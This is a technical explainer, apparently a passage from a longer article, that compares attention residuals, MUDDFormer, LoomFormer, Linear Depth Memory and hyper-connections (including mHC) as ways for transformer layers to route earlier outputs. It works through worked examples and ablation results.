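This gives exactly the result of a single softmax over all the sources. In the first worked example, treat (2, 0) and (0, 1) as finished sources and (3, 3) as the partial sum. For the pseudo-query (1, 0), the first phase gives A = (8.23, 1.00) and Z = 5.11. The partial sum has a score of 1 and adds 2.72 × (3, 3) to A and 2.72 to Z. The result is (16.38, 9.15) / 7.83, or (2.09, 1.17) as before. (Real implementations also subtract the largest score from all of them first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

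The benefit is less traffic between the processor and its memory, which often limits speed more than arithmetic does. *Attention Residuals* counts this traffic per sublayer and token in units of d, the length of the vector, for a model with 128 sublayers in eight groups of 16. A standard residual connection needs 3d and Block AttnRes needs 5.5d. Full AttnRes needs 24d if it follows the same schedule, using the groups only to order the work and keeping all outputs separate. Rereading every earlier output at every sublayer would take about 127d on average by the same method of counting.

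A query that depended on the token's current state would rule out the first phase, because the model couldn't compute the query for the tenth sublayer of a block until the ninth had finished.

Fixed queries also confine routing to a small part of the vector space. K3's vectors have 7,168 entries, but its 186 pseudo-queries can span at most 186 directions. Changing a source in any direction perpendicular to those can affect its scores only through the source's overall length. Su used this to rotate the vectors in six smaller trained models so that every pseudo-query needed only 64 or 128 entries. The logits matched the originals to within about 10^−12.

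### Which parts matter

The Kimi Team ran ablations, experiments that change one component of the design at a time. The model had 16 layers, or 32 sublayers, and used 436 million parameters for each token. The losses below are in nats. Full AttnRes had a loss 0.029 lower than the standard model, which means it gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average.

| Version | Loss | Share of the full gain |
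|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 1.766 | 0% |
| Full AttnRes | 1.737 | 100% |
| Full, with a query computed from the token | 1.731 | 121% |
| Full, with sigmoid instead of softmax | 1.741 | 86% |
| Full, without key normalisation | 1.743 | 79% |
| Full, with input-independent weights | 1.749 | 59% |
| Block AttnRes, four sublayers per block | 1.746 | 69% |
| Last eight outputs and the embedding only | 1.764 | 7% |

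The smallest differences here may be due to chance. When Su trained a half-billion-parameter Block AttnRes model three times with different random seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.001.

Computing the query from the token lowered the loss by a further 0.006 but required a d × d matrix in each sublayer. With vectors of 1,168 entries and 32 sublayers, these matrices add about 44 million parameters, a tenth of what the model otherwise uses per token. The 32 pseudo-queries have about 37,000 entries in total. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra parameters. The Kimi Team kept the fixed query because of these added parameters and the slower memory access.

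Sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. *Attention Residuals* attributes sigmoid's slightly worse result to softmax's "competitive normalization", which makes the weights sum to 1. That can't be quite right, because the sublayer normalises its input and so cancels any common factor, including the softmax denominator. That leaves the shapes of the two functions to explain the difference. Softmax can still separate high-scoring sources where sigmoid has levelled off. For scores of 3 and 5, softmax makes the second weight 7.4 times the first, while sigmoid gives weights of 0.95 and 0.99.

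Removing key normalisation raised the loss by 0.006 in the full version and by 0.004 in the block version, from 1.746 to 1.750. These results don't support the paper's expectation that normalisation would matter more for blocks, whose sums can differ greatly in size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports better performance when the key normalisation includes a learned scale for each entry. If each sublayer has its own scales, the pseudo-query could already represent their effect, since multiplying its entries by the same numbers gives the same scores. The scales may just make training easier.

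The sliding window, which kept only the last eight outputs and the embedding, gained almost nothing. The Kimi Team concludes that selective access to distant layers matters more than access to many nearby ones. However, this version has no running sum, so any output older than eight sublayers is lost unless a later sublayer has written it again. The result therefore shows that distant outputs need to remain available in some form, but it doesn't show that sublayers have to select among them.

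The block-size results show that a substantial part of the benefit comes from keeping the embedding separate, without any selection among sublayer outputs. Blocks of two and four sublayers both gave a loss of 1.746, and blocks of 8, 16 and 32 gave 1.748, 1.753 and 1.757. The network has 32 sublayers, so a block of 32 covers all of it, and each sublayer can only balance the embedding against one running sum. This alone achieved 31% of the full gain, far more than the sliding window did.

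Finer access doesn't always lower the loss. In Su's half-billion-parameter models, the standard model reached a loss of 2.997, Full AttnRes reached 2.972, and 16 blocks of three sublayers reached 2.964. Most of these configurations had only one training run, but the gap between the full and block versions is several times the variation between seeds. Grouping changes the sources as well as their number, because outputs in the same block can reinforce or cancel each other before the model computes a key from their sum.

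### Why did fixed weights work here but not in DenseFormer?

The Kimi Team made the weights input-independent in one version by replacing the queries and keys with one learned number for each pair of sublayer and source. This version kept 59% of the gain. DenseFormer, which also uses constant weights, had a loss of 1.767 and showed no gain.

*Attention Residuals* takes DenseFormer's result as evidence for input-dependent weights, but its own ablation weakens that argument. Making the weights depend on the token lowered the loss by 0.012, from 1.749 to 1.737. The two designs with constant weights differ by 0.018, a larger gap that input dependence can't explain.

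One possible explanation is how often the model mixes its sources. The original design by Pagliardini and colleagues mixes them only once per layer, so the feed-forward sublayer has no weights of its own and reads the same average as the attention sublayer before it, plus the attention output. The ablation gives each sublayer its own weights. If this difference is the cause, the result supports the complaint that attention and feed-forward sublayers need different mixtures.

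DenseFormer also averages running totals, since each layer's result includes the input that the layer carried over. It can still represent any fixed weighting of whole layers. Its weights can be negative, and a layer's input is a known mixture of earlier results, so subtracting that mixture from the layer's result leaves what the layer added. DenseFormer may be harder to train, though, because isolating one layer's contribution takes several weights that cancel precisely.

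It's also unclear which version of DenseFormer the Kimi Team trained. If it was the simplified form in their paper, which applies constants to individual sublayer outputs, its sources were the same as in the ablation, and the explanation has to lie in details such as how the weights were initialized and how quickly they could change during training.

The shape of the network may matter too. Pagliardini and colleagues reported their gains in deep, narrow models, such as one with 48 layers and vectors of 512 entries. Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish DenseFormer from the standard design on 12 benchmarks in a 24-layer model. DenseFormer may need a deep, narrow network to show a benefit. But depth alone can't explain the gap in the Kimi Team's experiments, where constant weights did help a 16-layer model. A more direct test would repeat the constant-weight ablation with each layer's attention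 and feed-forward sublayers sharing one set of weights. If the loss rose towards 1.767, the separate weights would be the likely reason.

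## How else can a layer choose among earlier outputs?

AttnRes gives each sublayer a fixed pseudo-query and applies one routing weight to each entire earlier output. It uses the same vector to score an output and to supply its content. Related designs each change one or two of these choices. Their ablations are the best evidence on which choices matter, though most come from small models and single training runs.

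### Weights from the current token

In AttnRes, a source's score depends on what the source contains and not on the token's current state. MUDDFormer does the reverse. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MUDDFormer*, computed all the weights for the next layer from x_i, the token's vector after layer i:

(A_0, …, A_i) = GELU(RMSNorm(x_i) W_1) W_2 + a

next input = A_0 x_0 + A_1 x_1 + … + A_i x_i

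W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, a is a list of learned constants, and GELU is a smooth version of the function that sets negative entries to zero. MUDDFormer has no softmax, so its weights can be negative. Isolating one layer's contribution requires negative weights because the sources are running totals, as in DenseFormer. At the start of training, W_2 is zero and the constants select only the latest total, so the network starts as a standard transformer.

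This method makes the weights depend on the token with few extra parameters. Its matrices add 0.23% to the parameter count of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. W_1 has only one column per source, whereas the Kimi Team's token-computed query required a d × d matrix in every sublayer. The model still can't compute the weights for several layers in advance, which AttnRes does in its first phase.

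MUDDFormer also makes four mixes per layer instead of one. An attention sublayer uses its input as the basis for queries, keys and values, and the residual connection carries a fourth copy past it. With a separate mix for each role, the sublayer computes (leaving out normalisation)

Attention(x^Q, x^K, x^V) + x^R

Attention passes a token's values to other tokens. Computing those values from their own mix of earlier outputs lets a layer send an early output to other tokens without adding it to the current token's stream.

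Xiao and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a model with 405 million parameters:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 11.68 |
| Constant weights, one mix | 11.44 |
| Constant weights, four mixes | 11.27 |
| Token-dependent weights, one mix | 11.09 |
| Token-dependent weights, four mixes | 10.83 |

Using four mixes and making the weights depend on the token both help, and token dependence helps more. Four mixes with constant weights give just under half of the full improvement, fairly close to the 59% that constant weights kept in the Kimi Team's ablation.

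Making the later feed-forward sublayers larger and the earlier ones smaller lowered the perplexity to 10.77. Switching a single role back to a plain residual connection then raised it to 10.89 for queries, 10.90 for keys, 11.05 for values and 11.14 for the carried-over copy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that values benefit most, but by these numbers the carried-over copy does.

Heddes, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCrossAttention*, also gave queries, keys and values separate mixes. Although they describe the weights as input-dependent, the weights depend on the sources, as in AttnRes, and not on a query computed from the current token. For entry c of source v_i, the weight is

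b_ic + ReLU(w · v_i)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector w acts as a pseudo-query, without the softmax or the key normalisation. The learned constants b_ic let a layer read different entries of the same source at different strengths.

In six-layer models, perplexity fell from 18.96 to 18.67 with one constant per source, 18.38 with one constant per entry, 18.33 with the ReLU term, and 18.00 with three separate mixes. The input-dependent term contributed 0.05 of the total improvement of 0.96, which seems to contradict the MUDDFormer result. But this is weak evidence against input dependence, because w starts at zero, where ReLU has a slope of zero by the usual convention. Unless the implementation treated that point differently, w received no gradient and the term stayed at zero throughout training.

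Heddes and colleagues also tried shortening the list of sources to the embedding, the last two layer outputs and the sum of everything in between. In a 24-layer model this gave a perplexity of 14.39, against 14.35 with every output separate and 15.13 for the standard transformer, so it kept 95% of the improvement. The Kimi Team's sliding window, which dropped older outputs altogether, kept 7%. The models differ in other ways too, but the contrast helps to explain why the sliding window did so badly, and it suggests that most of the distant outputs can share a single sum.

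### What a reader scores and what it receives

In Delta Attention Residuals, the ordinary residual stream stays in place and the routed mix is added to it. With individual sublayer outputs as sources, the input to sublayer l is

h_l = (v_0 + … + v_(l-1)) + (α_0 v_0 + … + α_(l-1) v_(l-1))

Each source therefore has a total weight of 1 + α_i, which lies between 1 and 2, so a sublayer can emphasise an output but can't drop one. The sharp routing that Luo and colleagues report is thus less selective than the same softmax weights would be in AttnRes. A softmax weight of 0.6 in their design gives one source a total weight of 1.6 while every other source keeps at least 1. In AttnRes, the same 0.6 leaves 0.4 for all the other sources together.

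Like AttnRes, this design computes the same function as a standard transformer when the pseudo-queries are zero and the sources add up to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore convert a trained model to this design without initially changing its predictions.

The retained stream complicates Luo and colleagues' comparison of separate outputs with running totals. A later paper by the same researchers, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026), allows a closer comparison. Both papers include a network with 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 entries in which the mix replaced the stream. With running totals as sources, the loss rose from 3.391 for the standard model to 3.458. With separate outputs, it fell from 2.894 to 2.759.

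That favours separate outputs, but the training texts and the number of steps differed. In another set of runs, on general web text, separate outputs also did worse than the standard stream at this size. Those runs started from random pseudo-queries, which may be why separate outputs did worse.

A design can also keep the sources and change how it scores them. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su computed scores from only the last r entries of each output:

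s_i = q_l · RMSNorm(last r entries of v_i)

The pseudo-query q_l also has r entries, but the reader still receives the whole of v_i. Training can then use the last r entries of v_i for scoring and the others for content that doesn't affect this score. In half-billion-parameter models with vectors of 1,024 entries and eight depth blocks, the mean loss over three runs was 2.944 using 128 entries and 2.973 using all of them. Using a quarter of the entries instead of all of them also lowered the loss from 2.800 to 2.780 at one billion parameters and from 2.738 to 2.706 at four billion.

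A control experiment counts against the idea that separating address from content explains the result. Su normalised the whole output before taking the last 128 entries, so the other entries could still affect the score through the vector's overall length. The loss was just as good, at 2.943.

The control is also identical to standard AttnRes with seven-eighths of each pseudo-query held at zero. Standard AttnRes can represent everything the control can, so the improvement must come from how the model learns. One possible cause is how fast routing changes. The Adam optimiser, which Su used for part of each model, moves every entry of a vector by a similar amount per step. If Adam trained the pseudo-queries, 1,024 entries could change a score up to eight times as fast as 128. Training full-width pseudo-queries at an eighth of the learning rate would test this.

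Narrow keys also spread the weight over more sources. At the final read with all outputs as sources, 64-entry keys raised the effective number of sources from 19 to 37. This number is 1 when one source has all the weight and equals the number of sources when they share it equally. But spreading the weight isn't an advantage in itself. When Su widened the keys from 16 to 512 entries, the effective number fell from 45 to 30 and the loss improved.

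Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Attention Residuals*, separated address and content by keeping two versions of each block sum, b_r^0 and b_r^1. Each version supplies the keys for reading the other:

α_r^0 ∝ exp(q^0 · RMSNorm(b_r^1)) and h^0 = Σ α_r^0 b_r^0

The second read, h^1, swaps the roles, and the sublayer receives a weighted sum of h^0 and h^1. These two versions differ because the model scales each sublayer output by a separate gate for each version before adding it. The gates are numbers between 0 and 2, computed for each token. If a block contained only one sublayer, the two versions would differ only in length, and key normalisation would remove that difference. The smallest useful block is therefore one layer with its two sublayers.

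At one billion parameters, the two-stream model had a loss of 2.684, against 2.704 for Block AttnRes and 2.716 for the standard model. In smaller models with matched parameter counts, every two-stream version beat AttnRes, including one in which each stream supplied its own keys. So a second stream helps even when the streams don't exchange keys, although Yu and colleagues found that exchanging them improved the result further. A single-stream version that separated address from content, by giving each source its own learned matrix for the content, did worse than plain AttnRes. This may be because those matrices took parameters away from the feed-forward sublayers.

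### One mix or several?

Multi-Head Attention Residuals cut each vector into H slices and route each slice separately. For slice h, written with the subscript [h], the weights and the result are

α_i^(h) = softmax over i of q_h · RMSNorm(v_i)_[h]

h_[h] = Σ α_i^(h) v_i,[h]

The H short queries together have as many entries as one pseudo-query, so the change adds no parameters.

In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team tried 16 slices on Block AttnRes, and the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that the best mixture of sources is largely the same for the whole vector. Luo and colleagues argue the opposite, that different parts of the vector need different mixtures. Their losses at three sizes were:

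| Parameters | Standard | One mix | Four or eight mixes | 16 mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.970 | 2.969 | 2.996 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.876 | 2.848 | 2.895 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.759 | 2.754 | 2.825 |

Sixteen mixes was the only setting both teams tested, and it was worse than one mix in every comparison. The Kimi Team's result doesn't rule out a benefit from four or eight mixes, and one setting isn't enough to support the team's conclusion about the whole vector.

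The evidence for four or eight mixes is also weak. The improvements over one mix are 0.001, 0.028 and 0.006, each from a single training run. Based on batch size and number of steps, the two larger models trained on about 0.66 billion tokens, compared with 88 billion for the Kimi Team's model. Differences so early in training may not last. Luo and colleagues also used individual outputs as sources, while the Kimi Team used sums of four. Nobody has tested whether this difference affects the best number of slices.

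Too many slices may do harm by damaging the content. Features can point in any direction, so a feature often extends over several slices, and weighting those slices unequally changes its direction. Short keys are an unlikely reason, because sixteen slices of a 1,024-entry vector have 64 entries each, and keys of that length worked almost as well as the best ones in Su's experiments.

Suppose a model represents one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), and a source contains only the first. Each slice is one entry wide, and a layer weights the first slice by 0.9 and the second by 0.1. The result is (0.9, 0.1), which equals 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1), so the second feature now seems almost as strong as the first. Training can avoid this by keeping each feature within one slice, but narrower slices make that harder.

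DeepCrossAttention's constants weight each entry of an earlier output separately, the finest possible division, yet they lowered perplexity. They distort the output in the same way for every token, so the matrices that read the result can learn to compensate. A fixed correction can't compensate for routing weights that vary from token to token.

Varied sources may matter more than the number of queries. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model whose readers have four queries and four different versions of each source. Replacing the four versions with identical copies, but keeping all four queries, raised the loss from 1.847 to 1.862. *M3Former* (2026) combines slicing with MUDDFormer's approach by using the current token to compute weights for each group of entries. Settling the disagreement about slices would require training models with 1, 4, 8 and 16 mixes on tens of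 billions of tokens, with several runs each and both kinds of source.

### Choosing among attention heads

In all the designs so far, the smallest source a layer can choose is the output of a whole sublayer or layer. An attention sublayer adds up the outputs of its heads before any later sublayer can read them, so later sublayers can't weight each head separately.

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, explain why this could matter. Suppose A and B are heads in one layer, and C and D are heads in a later one. At one token, C should read A and D should read B. At the next, C should read B and D should read A. In a standard transformer, fixed matrices determine which heads can pass information to each other. These matrices must connect all four pairs to serve both tokens, so C and D always receive both outputs. The model can silence a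 head by making it attend to an uninformative token, but that cuts all the head's connections. AttnRes doesn't help, because A and B share a routing weight and C and D share an input.

The argument covers direct connections between heads. A feed-forward sublayer between them could also redirect information depending on the token, though this would use up neurons and depth.

Their design, LoomFormer, gives each token a second store beside the residual stream, a matrix M with a fixed number of rows called slots. Each slot is as wide as one head's output. Head i writes its output o_i with a key k_i, which determines how much of the output goes into each slot. A later head reads with a query q, which weights the slots:

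M = Σ k_i ⊗ o_i and u = q M = Σ (q · k_i) o_i

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each entry of the key by the whole output, which gives one row per slot. The routing weight for head i is q · k_i. The model computes keys and queries from the token's residual stream, and each head has separate queries for its query, key and value inputs.

Suppose there are two slots, and head A writes with key (1, 0) and head B with key (0, 1). A reader with query (1, 0) gets exactly A's output, and one with query (0, 1) gets exactly B's. If a third head C writes with key (0.6, 0.8), the first reader gets A's output plus 0.6 times C's. So when there are more active heads than slots, their outputs interfere. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has 64 slots for the outputs of 1,024 heads, and its feed-forward sublayers write to the same slots.

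The values that attention moves between tokens come only from M, while the residual stream supplies position information and determines where to read and write. Feed-forward sublayers read only the residual stream, and a second, smaller feed-forward module writes to M. After the embedding, content from the residual stream can enter M only through this module.

In a model with 432 million parameters, the loss was 2.266, against 2.443 for a standard transformer. Xiao and colleagues then replaced the computed keys and queries with constants:

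| Version | Loss | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LoomFormer | 2.266 | 100% |
| Constant write keys | 2.283 | 90% |
| Constant read queries | 2.310 | 75% |
| Both constant | 2.344 | 56% |

Token-dependent reading matters more than token-dependent writing. Even when neither depends on the token, LoomFormer keeps more than half of its advantage. Xiao and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to a standard transformer with a wider residual stream, so this part of the gain doesn't come from choosing connections for each token.

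*Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026) makes routing finer in another way. Its attention reads keys and values from earlier layers along with those of the token sequence, so one step can choose among both layers and tokens.

### Reading from and writing to a memory

González-Martínez and colleagues describe designs of this kind with two operations on a memory S that each token carries through the network:

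v_l = f_l(Read(S_(l-1), q_(l-1))) and S_l = Write(S_(l-1), k_l, v_l)

Sublayer l reads its input with a query, computes an output v_l and writes it back under a key k_l. The standard running sum needs neither a query nor a key, while AttnRes uses both to read from its list of outputs. González-Martínez and colleagues apply this description to the standard stream, AttnRes, hyper-connections and a design of their own, Linear Depth Memory. It also fits the other designs:

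| Design | Stored for each token | What determines a reader's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One running sum | Nothing, all weights are 1 |
| Full AttnRes | Every sublayer output | A fixed query and the whole source |
| Low-Rank AttnRes | Every output or block sum | A fixed query and a few entries of the source |
| Multi-Head AttnRes | Every sublayer output | A fixed query and the source, slice by slice |
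| Delta AttnRes | Every output, plus the running sum | A fixed query and the source, on top of a weight of 1 |
| Dual AttnRes | Two versions of each block sum | A fixed query and the other version |
| DeepCrossAttention | Every layer output | Constants, a fixed query and the source |
| MUDDFormer | The running total after each layer | The token's current vector |
| LoomFormer | The running sum and a matrix | The current vector and the keys used for writing |
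| Linear Depth Memory | The running sum and two kinds of matrix | The current vector and the keys used for writing |

Methods differ mainly in whether they store earlier outputs in a list that grows with depth or in a memory of fixed size. A list preserves each output exactly but takes more space in deeper networks. A fixed-size memory has to combine outputs, so what a layer retrieves depends on how well the keys separate them.

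Linear Depth Memory reduces this interference. Its simplest form adds v_l k_l^T to a matrix M, which is LoomFormer's way of writing applied to whole sublayer outputs, and a reader receives the ordinary stream plus M q. In the full version, M is instead the matrix that best reproduces all the stored outputs from their keys, which means that it minimises

Σ ‖v_i − M k_i‖²

The actual objective also weights the outputs and penalises large entries in M. When a new output arrives, the model computes what M already returns for the new key and stores only the difference between that and the new output.

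Take an output a with key (1, 0) and an output b with key (0.6, 0.8). If the matrix M is built by simple addition, a query of (1, 0) returns a + 0.6b. The best-fitting M reproduces both outputs exactly, so the same query returns a alone. Exact recovery requires the keys to be linearly independent, so it can't work for more keys than each key has entries. With more keys than that, M can generally only approximate the outputs.

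The update needs a second matrix, which tracks how the keys overlap, and it must process outputs one at a time. This would be slow across the tokens of a long text, which models normally process in parallel during training. Applying the update across depth loses little parallelism, because the sublayers already run one after another. Hyper-connections also write every output into a fixed-size memory, but their memory is the residual stream itself, widened into several parallel copies.

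## How do hyper-connections widen the stream?

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as the original. Every sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and adds its output back to each stream with a different weight. The streams can also mix with one another between sublayers. Zhu, Huang and colleagues introduced the design in *Hyper-Connections* (2024), a year and a half before attention residuals, to avoid a trade-off in earlier residual designs. Normalising on the direct path makes gradients vanish, while leaving that path unnormalised tends to make the vectors of neighbouring layers too similar.

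The attention and feed-forward modules don't change. Each still takes in one vector of C entries and returns another of the same size, so four streams give each token four times the storage with hardly any extra arithmetic.

### Reading, writing and mixing

Let X_l be a table with one row per stream, as it stands when sublayer l begins. The update is

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_post^T f_l(H_pre X_l)

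H_pre contains n read weights, which combine the streams into the sublayer's input. H_post contains n write weights, which set how much of the sublayer's output is added to each stream. H_res is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams, and its first row contains the weights for combining the old streams into the new first stream. All streams start as copies of the token embedding. With one stream and all weights fixed at 1, this is the ordinary residual connection.

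Four streams need 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 coefficients per sublayer. The model computes them for each token from the current streams and adds a learned constant to each coefficient.

Take two streams, A and B, and an embedding of (2, 1). The numbers are invented.

| Step | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Sublayer 1 outputs (0, 4), written with weights 1 and 0 | (2, 5) | (2, 1) |
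| Mixing: each stream keeps 0.75 of itself and takes 0.25 of the other | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Sublayer 2 outputs (3, 0), written with weights 0 and 1 | (2, 4) | (5, 2) |

Sublayer 2 reads the streams before the mixing step. With a read weight of 0.5 on each stream, its input is (2, 3), which is the embedding plus half of output 1. A third sublayer can read stream A alone and get the embedding plus 0.75 of output 1, without any of output 2. If it reads stream B alone, it gets the embedding, 0.25 of output 1 and all of output 2. In a standard transformer, the third sublayer would get (5, 5), the sum of the embedding and both outputs.

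### Why free mixing can blow up

In a standard transformer, the direct path from one sublayer to a much later one multiplies the stream by 1 at every step. Hyper-connections multiply it by a stream-mixing matrix instead, so the direct path across many sublayers is the product of their matrices. For example, if two identical streams each keep all of themselves and add 0.1 of the other, they grow by a factor of 1.1 per sublayer and are about 3,000 times as large after 84 sublayers. Gradients pass through the same matrices in reverse and grow in the same way.

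In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) report growth of this size in a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams that they trained at DeepSeek. They multiplied the matrices between pairs of sublayers and took the largest absolute row sum of each product, which is an upper bound on how much a signal can grow in the forward pass. The largest absolute column sum gives the same bound for gradients in the backward pass. These bounds peaked at about 3,000. The loss and the size of the gradients also surged at around step 12,000.

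The gain is a worst case that occurs only if the streams align to reinforce one another. The unconstrained model also finished training and beat the standard one on all eight benchmarks. But the instability has appeared elsewhere. *cmHC* (2026) trained small models on educational web text and found that the average gradient norm for a 24-sublayer network was 2.7 with unconstrained mixing and 0.4 with DeepSeek's constrained version. On a second dataset, the gap was much smaller, 0.5 versus 0.4.

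### Constrained mixing

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), DeepSeek's version, require H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Because the rows sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't produce an entry larger than the largest existing one. The column sums keep the total of all streams unchanged and ensure that the same bound applies to gradients in the backward pass.

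These properties still hold after any number of sublayers. Let u be a column of ones. Each row of a matrix A sums to 1 exactly when Au = u. If this is true of both A and B, then (AB)u = A(Bu) = Au = u, so each row of the product also sums to 1. The same argument works for columns, and multiplying matrices without negative entries can't produce negative entries. The set of these matrices is therefore closed under multiplication, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model series that uses mHC, gives as the reason deep stacks remain stable.

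The constraint also has a consequence for what the streams contain. Since mixing doesn't change their total, the average of the streams changes only when a sublayer writes:

new average = old average + (average write weight) × output

The average is therefore an ordinary residual stream with adjustable write weights, and the extra capacity lies in the differences between the streams. Mixing can never remove an output from this average, so a later sublayer has to cancel it by writing its opposite, as in a standard transformer.

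To get a doubly stochastic matrix, mHC first computes an unrestricted one and takes the exponential of each entry, which makes all entries positive. The Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), the first round gives

- columns: (0.75, 0.50) and (0.25, 0.50)
- rows: (0.60, 0.40) and (0.33, 0.67)

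and the second round ends at (0.632, 0.368) and (0.364, 0.636). The rows now sum to 1 exactly, and the columns to 0.995 and 1.005. Further rounds approach (0.634, 0.366) and (0.366, 0.634).

Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. Each round adjusts the rows last, so the remaining error is in the columns, which govern the gradients. In their 27-billion-parameter model, the largest gain over many sublayers was about 1.6 instead of 3,000.

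Twenty rounds aren't always enough to bring the column sums to 1. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) give a 3 × 3 matrix with some entries of 10^−13 whose columns still sum to about 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 after 20 rounds. In their trained models, about 28% of the input matrices had a largest entry at least 10^13 times the smallest. Column sums were off by up to 100% for single matrices, and by up to 220% for the product over a 24-layer network. These measurements don't conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who averaged their gains over tokens, which can hide such outliers. The errors did little visible harm in these small models, where mHC and an exact version reached similar losses.

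The exact version, mHC-lite, builds the mixing matrix from permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. In the two-stream example, the mixing step is 0.75 times "leave the streams in place" plus 0.25 times "swap them". Four streams have 24 possible orders, so the model computes 24 scores, turns them into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the 24 matrices. Each row and column of the result sums to 1 without repeated rescaling.

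The number of permutations grows quickly, to 40,320 for eight streams. Yang and Gao suggest using only a sample of them in that case. *TBP-mHC* (2026) describes an alternative called KromHC, which builds a large mixing matrix from smaller ones. For four streams, it can treat them as two pairs and use one 2 × 2 matrix to mix between the pairs and another to mix within them. Each 2 × 2 matrix has one free number, so KromHC has two in total, whereas a general doubly stochastic 4 × 4 matrix has nine. KromHC can therefore produce only some of the allowed mixtures.

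### How much of each earlier output a sublayer receives

Unrolling the update gives the weights for a depth mixing matrix like those of the other designs. Let r_l be the read weights of sublayer l, w_i the write weights of sublayer i as a column, A_j the stream-mixing matrix at sublayer j, and u again a column of ones:

| Input to | Embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
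| Sublayer 1 | r_1 u | | | |
| Sublayer 2 | r_2 A_1 u | r_2 w_1 | | |
| Sublayer 3 | r_3 A_2 A_1 u | r_3 A_2 w_1 | r_3 w_2 | |
| Sublayer 4 | r_4 A_3 A_2 A_1 u | r_4 A_3 A_2 w_1 | r_4 A_3 w_2 | r_4 w_3 |

Each entry is a single number that depends on how sublayer i writes its output, how the sublayers in between mix the streams, and how sublayer l reads them. Under mHC, the mixing matrices leave u unchanged, so the embedding's weight in the first column is the sum of the read weights.

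The reader controls only r_l, which has n entries however many outputs came before. In the two-stream example, a third sublayer with read weights a and b gets

- the embedding with weight a + b
- output 1 with weight 0.75a + 0.25b
- output 2 with weight b

The layer's weights for the embedding and output 2 determine its weight for output 1. No choice of the read weights a and b gives the layer output 1 alone. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 cancels the embedding but also adds −1 times output 2. mHC can't cancel the embedding at all, because its read weights are always positive. Full AttnRes can set the ratios among all three sources independently.

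The gap widens with depth. The last sublayer of a 54-sublayer network has 54 sources but, with four streams, only four read weights to choose among them. The streams hold 4C numbers, which can't in general preserve 54 separate vectors of C numbers each. So a later sublayer in a hyper-connected model reads a wider summary of the earlier outputs, while one in Full AttnRes reads the individual outputs. *Attention Residuals* says that multi-stream methods "still condition on the immediate predecessor's state".

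The same paper expresses the difference as a rank. Any rectangular block of the table below the diagonal has some later sublayers as rows and some earlier outputs as columns. In a standard transformer or a highway network, all the rows of such a block are multiples of one pattern. With n streams, they are combinations of at most n patterns, and with Full AttnRes, every row can have its own pattern.

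Like hyper-connections, Block AttnRes stores sums of sublayer outputs. But it assigns each output to a sum based on the sublayer's position in the network, and a finished sum never changes. In hyper-connections, the write weights divide each output among the streams, differently for each token, and later mixing can redistribute it. In both designs, sublayers can still separate outputs by direction, as in a standard transformer.

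### Linear and softmax attention over depth

The entries of the table resemble attention scores. The read weights play the part of a query, the write weights that of a key, and the mixing matrices in between act like a position signal that changes the match between them. Without mixing, the weight of output i is just the dot product r_l · w_i, and the input to sublayer l, leaving out the embedding, is

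Σ (r_l · w_i) v_i = r_l (Σ w_i ⊗ v_i)

LoomFormer reads its slots in the same way, and here the n streams store the sum in brackets. This is called linear attention because each weight is linear in the query. The sum doesn't depend on the reader, so a model can discard the individual outputs after adding them.

AttnRes instead uses the exponential of a dot product. An exponential can't be split exactly into a few numbers from the reader and a few from the source, so no small sum works for every possible query, and the model has to keep the sources themselves. González-Martínez and colleagues replace the exponential in softmax attention over depth with a plain dot product, which gives the simplest form of Linear Depth Memory.

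Softmax's exponential also allows sharper selection. Suppose a query gives two sources scores of 1 and 0.8. Linear attention weights them in the ratio 1.25 to 1, and scaling the query up tenfold doesn't change that. With softmax, the same scaling raises the ratio from 1.2 to 7.4. As in LoomFormer, outputs also interfere when they outnumber the slots, and hyper-connections usually have only four streams for dozens of outputs.

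AttnRes and mHC also get their queries and keys from different sources. In AttnRes, each sublayer has a fixed query, and the key comes from the finished output. In mHC, the query depends on the token's current streams, and the key depends on the streams as they were before the sublayer ran. The output itself therefore doesn't affect where mHC stores it.

### Changing or dropping the mixing

Several papers from 2026 revise mHC because its streams hardly mix after training. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that the mixing matrices often stay close to the identity matrix, so they leave each stream almost unchanged.

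*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) attributes this to the constraint. Averaging makes streams more alike. In the worked example, the second entries of the two streams were 5 and 1 before mixing and 4 and 2 after it, so mixing halved the difference. The only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve all differences are the permutations, which don't combine streams. If a model benefits from keeping its streams distinct, training may therefore push it to avoid mixing them.

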